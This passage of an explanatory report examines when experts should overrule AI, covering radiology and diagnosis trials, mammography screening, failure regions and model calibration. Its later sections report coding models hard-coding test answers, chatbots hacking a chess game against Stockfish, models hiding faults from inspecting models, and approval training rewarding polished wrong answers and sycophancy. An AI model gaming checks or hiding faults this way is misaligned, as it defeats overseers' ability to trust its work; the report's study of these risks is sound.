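"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds without the AI, and "AI evidence" is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the information the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own opinion.

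That model also assumes that the radiologists made a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put one patient's chance at 40%. The AI gives 30% based on the same shadow. The best estimate is probably somewhere between the two. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence becomes more suspicious and, with the estimated weights, ends up at 50%.

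If the radiologist made the same mistake but gave the AI full weight, their answer would be 72%. Simply training radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. Underweighting alone doesn't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves.

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained the most. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, again found that people underweight AI advice, though they give it more weight when they believe the AI is more accurate.

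### Overrides in a working hospital

Those radiologists had little time to get to know the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The share of AI-flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

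The radiologists may have learned how good the AI was, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two. The differences between colleagues are more revealing. Some rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been relying on the AI the right amount.

Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot. This may suggest that many of the overrides were wrong, and a yes/no override has to be right more than half the time to be worthwhile. But treatment could have dissolved some of the clots by then, and the patients who had another scan may not be typical.

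### Doctors with GPT-4

A language model can give reasons for its answer, which might help a doctor decide whether to accept it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested this with 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

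Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would probably have done much better by copying its answers. The scoring may have slightly favoured GPT-4 because it rewarded thorough written answers, which hurried doctors might not bother to give. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

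Later trials with GPT-4 had better results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a customised version pointed out where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians who used it scored 82% or 85%, depending on whose assessment came first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, so a better way of working together recovered much of the lost benefit but didn't help clinicians outperform the AI.

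The benefit also depends on the doctor. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement.

Doctors can trust an AI too much as well as too little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below its unaided level. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also reported signs of over-reliance among doctors who received suggestions during the consultation.

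### Microsoft's 83% against 36%

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

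*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in an earlier version of the study. Each hard case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results, revealing only what the doctor or AI has asked for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. It counts the diagnosis as correct if any difference would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

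MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles, including one that keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses and another that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, but it still leaves out a lot. The journal's cases all have a published diagnosis and most are unusual, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. Real patients also forget things and describe their symptoms vaguely, while the simulated patient answers in clear clinical language.

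When someone orders a test that isn't in the case file, the language model generates a made-up result that fits the case. The model has been given the diagnosis, so its responses could reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 of them and found none that did, but made-up results that always fit the case may be less confusing than real ones.

The comparison with physicians was also limited because they worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could have consulted specialists about a baffling case. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health would improve.

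For the question of when to overrule the system, the main limitation is that the doctors and MAI-DxO worked separately.

| Test | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Microsoft, very hard cases, 2026 | 36% | not tested | 83% |
| Microsoft, emergency cases, 2026 | 47% | not tested | 80% |

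The scores aren't comparable between studies, because the first two trials graded written reasoning and Microsoft graded the final diagnosis. But on the very hard cases, a doctor would have to be very selective about overruling the system. If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the system's, a rough calculation suggests that the system alone would be right in about 53% of cases, and the doctor alone in about 6%.

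Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO. The study will test how well the system prioritises patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently, so this study won't test doctors' decisions to overrule the system either.

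### Deciding in advance who reads what

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by dividing the cases between doctors and AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, to work out the best rule for sending each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. When missing a case is very harmful, the best rule sends 51% of X-rays to a radiologist, most of them without the AI's answer. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's answer with their own evidence, the best rule would show it to them far more often.

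That rule has not been used in practice, but Sweden's MASAI trial tested a simpler one on 105,934 women having mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own.

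Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. The medical reference service epocrates reports that specificity was the same in both groups, with screening correctly clearing 98.5% of women without cancer. Screening caught 73.8% of cancers in the comparison group, and the other published figures imply about 80% in the AI group.

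The trial also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, so chance could easily produce the difference, which AusDoc's headline calls a 12% cut. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

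Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found within two years otherwise. Earlier treatment may save some of these women, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

One likely reason AI helped here but not in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is that radiologists didn't have to decide how much a score should affect the number of readings. The rule decided that for them, and its designers could test it on many mammograms. The trial also followed women after a normal result, which gave the researchers feedback that an individual radiologist rarely gets. At MASAI's rates, a radiologist who read the mammograms of 5,000 women could learn from only eight or nine interval cancers, and only if someone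 reported them back.

But the rule only removes second readings, so the way radiologists read the mammograms must explain the extra cancers they found. They could see the AI's risk score and its marks on suspicious areas, but they still decided which women to call back for more tests.

MASAI also had no group in which radiologists chose for themselves when to use the AI, so the argument for a fixed rule depends on comparing studies of different tasks. The argument is plausible, and Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support it, but nobody has tested it directly in a trial like MASAI.

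### Losing the skill needed to disagree

A doctor who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors used AI for only some colonoscopies.

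The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall wasn't due to beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

The study couldn't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even if AI was the cause, three months is too short to tell whether the doctors had a lasting loss of skill or had only got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks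 without them.

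## How users learn where a system fails

To overrule an AI only when it is wrong, a doctor needs some idea of which cases it gets wrong. Doctors can learn its common mistakes by using it for a while, but this is a very slow way to discover that it fails on a kind of case they seldom see.

### What 200 good answers show

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of error on every case. The chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so someone who has checked *n* answers and found no errors can take 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 correct answers, the bound is 1.5%.

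Suppose a system has a failure region that contains 1% of cases. It errs on half of these and never errs elsewhere, so its overall error rate is 0.5%. After 200 cases, a user has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of having seen no errors, a 37% chance of having seen one, and a 26% chance of having seen more. The user needs about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and about 1,260 for the same chance of seeing at least three.

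One error rarely reveals the pattern. If an AI misses a fracture in an elderly patient whose X-ray came from an old machine and shows the wrist at an odd angle, the radiologist can't tell which of these factors mattered. The system also gets half the cases right in the region where it tends to fail, so a correct answer on the next such case may seem to refute the right explanation. Most real systems also make scattered errors outside that region. If this one erred on 2% of ordinary cases, the radiologist would see about four scattered errors for every one from the region.

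The bound also applies to the error rate across all cases, not to the rate within the region. Only about two of the 200 cases would come from the region, so the lack of errors is almost no evidence about how the system performs there. To lower the bound for the region to 10%, a user would need 30 cases from it without an error, which would take about 3,000 cases in all.

Only cases with a known outcome count towards *n*. A doctor who learns the outcome for one patient in ten has checked only 20 answers out of 200, so the bound is about 15%.

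The rule of three assumes that future cases will be like past ones. An opponent who chooses the cases breaks this assumption, as the cyclic attack on KataGo did after years of heavy use. In the example, an opponent who could steer every case into the region would raise the error rate from 0.5% to 50%, however long the system had run without an error. The bound also stops applying after an update, because the new version may fail on different cases.

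### Learning from mistakes

People can learn where a system fails when the conditions are good enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers play a game in which they inspected objects on a production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. In each round, players could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The game made it impossible to learn which objects were defective, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They got feedback after every round.

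On average, players got steadily better. One worker's choices show how gradual this was even with a simple pattern, in which Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker learned to reject Marvin's answers for small red circles but went on accepting them for small blue ones. The worker then learned to reject those too, but later accepted an answer for a small red circle again. The worker began to consistently reject answers for small circles of any colour only after about 45 rounds.

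Players did worse when Marvin had two failure regions, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more visible features. They could still learn a failure region when Marvin was wrong about only 85% of the objects in it, as long as Marvin was always right about the objects outside it. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside it, the share of players making the right choice stayed close to 50%.

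That last condition is the most like real use, since few systems fail only in one neat region. Real failure regions can also be much rarer than the ones in the game. Bansal and colleagues excluded the quarter of workers who did worst, to remove people who weren't trying. This exclusion may make learning look easier than it is.

Without feedback, people may not learn that an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss two-choice reasoning questions with language models, some of which always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the models arguing for the right answer persuaded them 67% of the time, and those arguing for the wrong answer 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. In a pretest,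 people had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so they had little knowledge of their own to judge the advice by. An expert working with a much stronger system may also know too little to judge its advice.

People who do see errors may still adjust too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Based on the tool's record, someone confident of giving it good instructions could justify bidding 45, 35 or 25 cents, respectively. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, a drop of 6 cents between the groups that saw one and five errors, where the record would justify a drop of 20. Bids did not differ significantly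 between people who saw errors on simple diagrams and those who saw them on complex ones.

### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned a system's weaknesses can be worse off when the system improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the AI with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version's errors are on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions about them.

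The researchers tested this with the production-line game. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some of the players. In one group, the update only shrank the failure region, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, and these players earned more than those whose Marvin never changed. In another group, the update introduced new errors, and these players earned less than those with no update because they had to learn the pattern again.

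Developers can measure this problem before releasing an update by taking the cases the old version got right and counting how many the new version also gets right. Bansal and colleagues did this for two types of model on three tasks, training the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. One new model for predicting deaths in hospital was better overall but got only 40% of the cases right that the old one had got right. In the other five comparisons, the figure was between 53% and 76%. Most updates are less drastic than these, so they may cause fewer new errors.

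Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors by minimising

*L* + λ*D*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors and *D* is an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. A larger λ makes the update less disruptive. In the tests, developers could have avoided some of the new errors at little cost in accuracy, but avoiding most of them cost more.

### Teaching people where a system fails

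Users can learn where a system fails from someone who already knows. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing them "behavior descriptions", which detail how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

Users who know about a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted failures in the AIs of a combat game. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that area and keep using the AI.

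Teaching users where a system fails is difficult. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), participants either answered questions about short passages themselves or left them to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. They first worked through nine teaching examples, found out after each whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a rule about when to trust it.

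Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote the right rules. Many of the others wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was actually good at questions about musicians. On a later test, those with the right rules scored 63 out of 100 and the others 54. The rules may not fully explain the difference, since people who learned them were probably more careful in general. Overall, people who had the lessons scored about the same as people who hadn't, although those without lessons had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding.

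The researchers had first examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small failure regions, so they simulated an AI with clearer ones. A system with few weaknesses is better to use, but it gives users fewer examples from which to learn where it fails.

A later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used real AI models and automated the search for failure regions. Its algorithm looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, and new users then practised on examples from it.

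| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together, no lessons | Together, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting traffic lights in blurred photos | 79.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 72.9% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good. They made no difference on the exam questions, where the AI (GPT-3.5) was much better than the participants. The researchers suggest this is because its explanations often included signs of uncertainty, which already gave people some warning of its errors. The experts in this report's fields mostly work with AI that outperforms them by a similar margin.

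### Do people and AI do better together?

Most experiments give people no lessons and little feedback. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups' performance in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

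In one study, an AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. On their own, people were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. They were only 55% accurate at detecting fake reviews, and the AI's help raised that to 69%, still below the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, experts tend to be worst at judging when to override a system that is much more accurate than they are.

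The average result is less settled than the contrast. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But a newer meta-analysis of generative AI by the same team, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

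In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that such results are too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten papers included feedback. In those, *g* was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in the rest, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

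This is a plausible reason for some of the losses, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Thirty trials are also too few to learn about a rare region. If the region holds 1% of cases, a participant has a 74% chance of seeing none of them in 30 trials.

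### Five ways to find a failure region

Users, developers and researchers have several ways to look for failures.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching outcomes | Common errors with quick, visible results | Rare regions, and errors nobody follows up |
| Comparing separately built systems | Errors that only one system makes | Errors the systems share |
| Searching for failures on purpose | Rare regions that the searcher can reach | Regions outside the search |
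| Testing against known truth | Differences in accuracy between types of case | Types that are missing from the test or that nobody separates out |
| Letting the system abstain | Cases the system rates as uncertain | Confident errors |

**Comparing systems** is useful before anyone knows the right answer, since two systems that disagree can't both be right. How much it reveals depends on how often they make the same errors. Suppose two systems answer yes/no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

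0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95.

If two systems are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and 95% of the first system's errors show up as disagreements. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6% of questions, and fewer than half of the first system's errors show up. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes a similar correlation between human and machine errors in its model of teams.

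Systems with similar training or design often fail together. Examples include the self-taught Go programs that lose to the cyclic attack, the two Lean kernels with the same bug in shared code, and the four co-folding programs that all got worse on unfamiliar complexes. These examples don't give a general value for ρ, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that even models from different families may make similar errors.

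A person can be a more independent check than another program. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because the people and the models made different errors. The meta-analyses mostly cover people who saw the AI's advice before making the final decision, so they don't contradict this result. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments is well known to work. A hospital might therefore get more from a doctor's opinion by recording it before the doctor sees the AI's.

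**Searching on purpose** is the fastest way to expose a rare region once someone can produce cases from it. In the earlier example, five cases from the region have a 97% chance of including an error, while a user who relies on ordinary cases needs about 700 of them for the same chance. Adversarial training found the ring in Go, and a search with AI found more bugs in Lean's kernel.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because a better search might find some. Automated searches can also be poor at identifying the exact region. When Mozannar and colleagues planted regions in three data sets, their algorithm's matches scored between 0.02 and 0.17, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A search also doesn't show how often a failure occurs in normal use.

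**Testing on cases with known answers** can supply that missing rate. A test of 10,000 typical cases would include about 100 from the region in the example, and the system would get about 50 of them wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be 99.5%, so the tester has to check these cases separately. The traffic-light model was 78% accurate on average, but sorting the photos by number of lights showed that it was 90% accurate on those with more than five and only 62% accurate on those with one to four.

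Even a large test can leave out important cases, such as chess fortresses with many pieces, record-breaking weather or a protein's second fold.

**Letting the system abstain** means users don't have to recognise for themselves where it fails. A developer can have it decline to answer when its confidence is low, or train a second model to decide whether the person or the AI should handle each case. Researchers call the second approach learning to defer. It can account for the person's weaknesses as well as the AI's, but the person's may change. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who becomes less accurate when there are many more patients than usual.

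A system that abstains when its confidence is low will still make confident errors. The Go program KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while it was losing a ring of stones, so a rule to abstain below 90% would not have stopped it. A stricter threshold catches more errors but leaves more work to people who may be worse at it.

The methods can cover some of each other's gaps. For example, developers can save the failures that a search finds and test every update on them. This is an easy way to catch old errors that have come back, but passing these tests is weak evidence that the whole region is safe, as the later attacks on KataGo showed.

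## Whether the same conditions hold for general-purpose AI

The systems in the earlier sections each do one job or a few closely related ones. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini write software, prove theorems, summarise contracts and give advice. The answers to the five questions about checking, confidence, feedback, stability and motive therefore vary by task, and sometimes within a single reply.

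### What a check lets through

A mathematician can check a chatbot's proof with Lean's kernel, just like any other proof, but most other work has weaker checks or none that can be finished in time.

| Check | Example | What a wrong answer needs to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A formal proof | A bug in the checker, or a statement that isn't the intended one |
| Partial | Software tests | Correct behaviour on the tested inputs |
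| None before acting | Business strategy, personal advice | A plausible argument |

Suppose a programmer tests a sorting function on 20 lists. A function that stores the 20 expected answers and returns nonsense for any other list will pass every test. Coding models trained to pass tests have learned tricks like this, because they get the same reward whether or not the code works.

Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that chatbots have also got round a test of skill in chess. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had several of them play Black against Stockfish, and some cheated. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game without any hint, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The researchers had told the models to win, so the models arguably did as asked, but a win no longer showed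 that a model had played good chess.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to hide faults in short programs. A fault counted only if the program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the model had chosen. Other models then inspected the code, and one particularly successful fault got past all but three of them.

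Answers about documents are also partly checkable, since a reader can look up each claim. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes using Claude Fable 5 to help write a paper. The model produced accurate tables from the results but also made three false claims about the study's design in the same confident tone. Sánchez found the false claims only by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source files. Someone who had checked a few numbers in the tables would have found them all correct and might have trusted the rest of the output. This is one anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

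Trust in general-purpose AI is hardest to calibrate when the AI gives advice. A company that enters a new market on a model's recommendation may wait years for the result, and it will never learn what would have happened otherwise. A hurricane forecaster learns within five days how accurate a forecast was, and has hundreds of similar forecasts to compare it with. Few companies make enough similar strategic decisions to build a comparable record.

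### Stated confidence

Users can ask a language model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way on six sets of questions. In one set, the models predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live, then stated the chance that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official life tables. Sánchez tested newer models on questions about a folder of invented financial documents.

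| Test | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, all questions | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues, lifespan to within one year | 34% | 10% |
| Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers marked 90% or higher | 98% | 81% |
| Sánchez, Claude Fable 5, answers marked 90% or higher | 94% | 89% |

Michael and colleagues found that the models, like people, were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a user can't correct the errors by subtracting a fixed amount from the models' confidence. One explanation is that confidence only loosely follows accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the others on the lifespan questions.

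Sánchez's figures come from only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers as wrong, so the models were probably somewhat less overconfident than the table suggests.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score, which also measures weather forecasts. They wrote 200 four-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

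The two best models there look very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. In the February 2026 results given in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with a calibration error of 50 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

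Part of this contrast comes from how the exam's creators chose the questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers generally considered a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. The answer key also has errors. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to one of those questions is scored as overconfident. But even if the exam exaggerates the problem, good calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee it on another, and an expert with an unusual question can't easily tell which set it resembles.

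Developers could help by publishing calibration measurements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration.

Asking a second company's model is an imperfect substitute. Sánchez compared models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional regrading. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the errors weren't independent under either grading.

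### How training changes confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, after which the probabilities they assign to answers on multiple-choice questions are reasonably well calibrated. Developers then train them to be helpful and to solve problems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this further training often damages calibration even when it improves accuracy.

Developers commonly train a language model using a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which teaches the main model to sound confident.

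Rewarding only correct answers avoids that bias but does not train a model to state its confidence accurately. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of being right and states a confidence *p*. If it gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is *q* whatever the value of *p*. A guess with a 10% chance of being right also earns more on average than "I don't know", which gets 0.

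*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the effect on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. As the model trained on mathematics problems with this kind of reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration got worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident errors in another family of open models rose to 2.79% of answers during further training, nearly ten times the earlier rate.

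Developers can change the reward. For example, they could subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. The average reward is then

*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

This is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. When it does, this also increases with *q*, so the model has as much reason as before to find the right answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models with an added calibration reward. Their calibration improved even on tasks unlike those in training, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration on such tasks substantially worse.

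Models may already contain the information needed for better confidence scores. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activations that predicts well whether an answer is right. Their stated confidence follows a different, almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the second to match the first improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Overconfidence therefore looks more like a fixable result of training than a limit on what models can estimate, but users still have to work with the confidence that today's products state.

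### A record that goes out of date

General-purpose models change often, and a new version can be worse at a given task. On one Scale Labs test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4, while version 1.3 scored 84.9. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, had by far the worst calibration.

A user's questions sometimes go to more than one model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI with an optional setting that passes any question Fable 5 refuses to Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93% with this setting and 56% when refusals counted as failures. A scientist who used Fable 5 with the setting on would build up a track record for a mixture of the two models.

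The inputs vary even more than the models. Sánchez asked six models the same 41 questions twice, once with only the documents that contained the answers and once with many irrelevant documents added. The added documents reduced every model's accuracy, by 4 to 18 percentage points. With them included, the models answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly when the answer took two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% when it took five. An analyst who formed an opinion of a model on short tasks with only relevant documents would trust it far too much on longer tasks with many irrelevant ones. Chess engines still fail in some kinds of position, even though the rules of chess keep positions within a narrow range by comparison.

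### What the training rewards

Stockfish's developers trained it to evaluate positions and win games, without regard to what users believe about those positions. It can badly misjudge a fortress, but its training did not favour errors that a grandmaster would fail to notice.

Training on human approval, by contrast, can reward wrong answers. If raters approve 80% of correct answers to some difficult question and 85% of polished wrong ones, training that increases approval will favour the polished wrong ones. This can happen because raters can't tell the difference, even if nobody plans to deceive them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that such training can also increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers towards what the user already believes.

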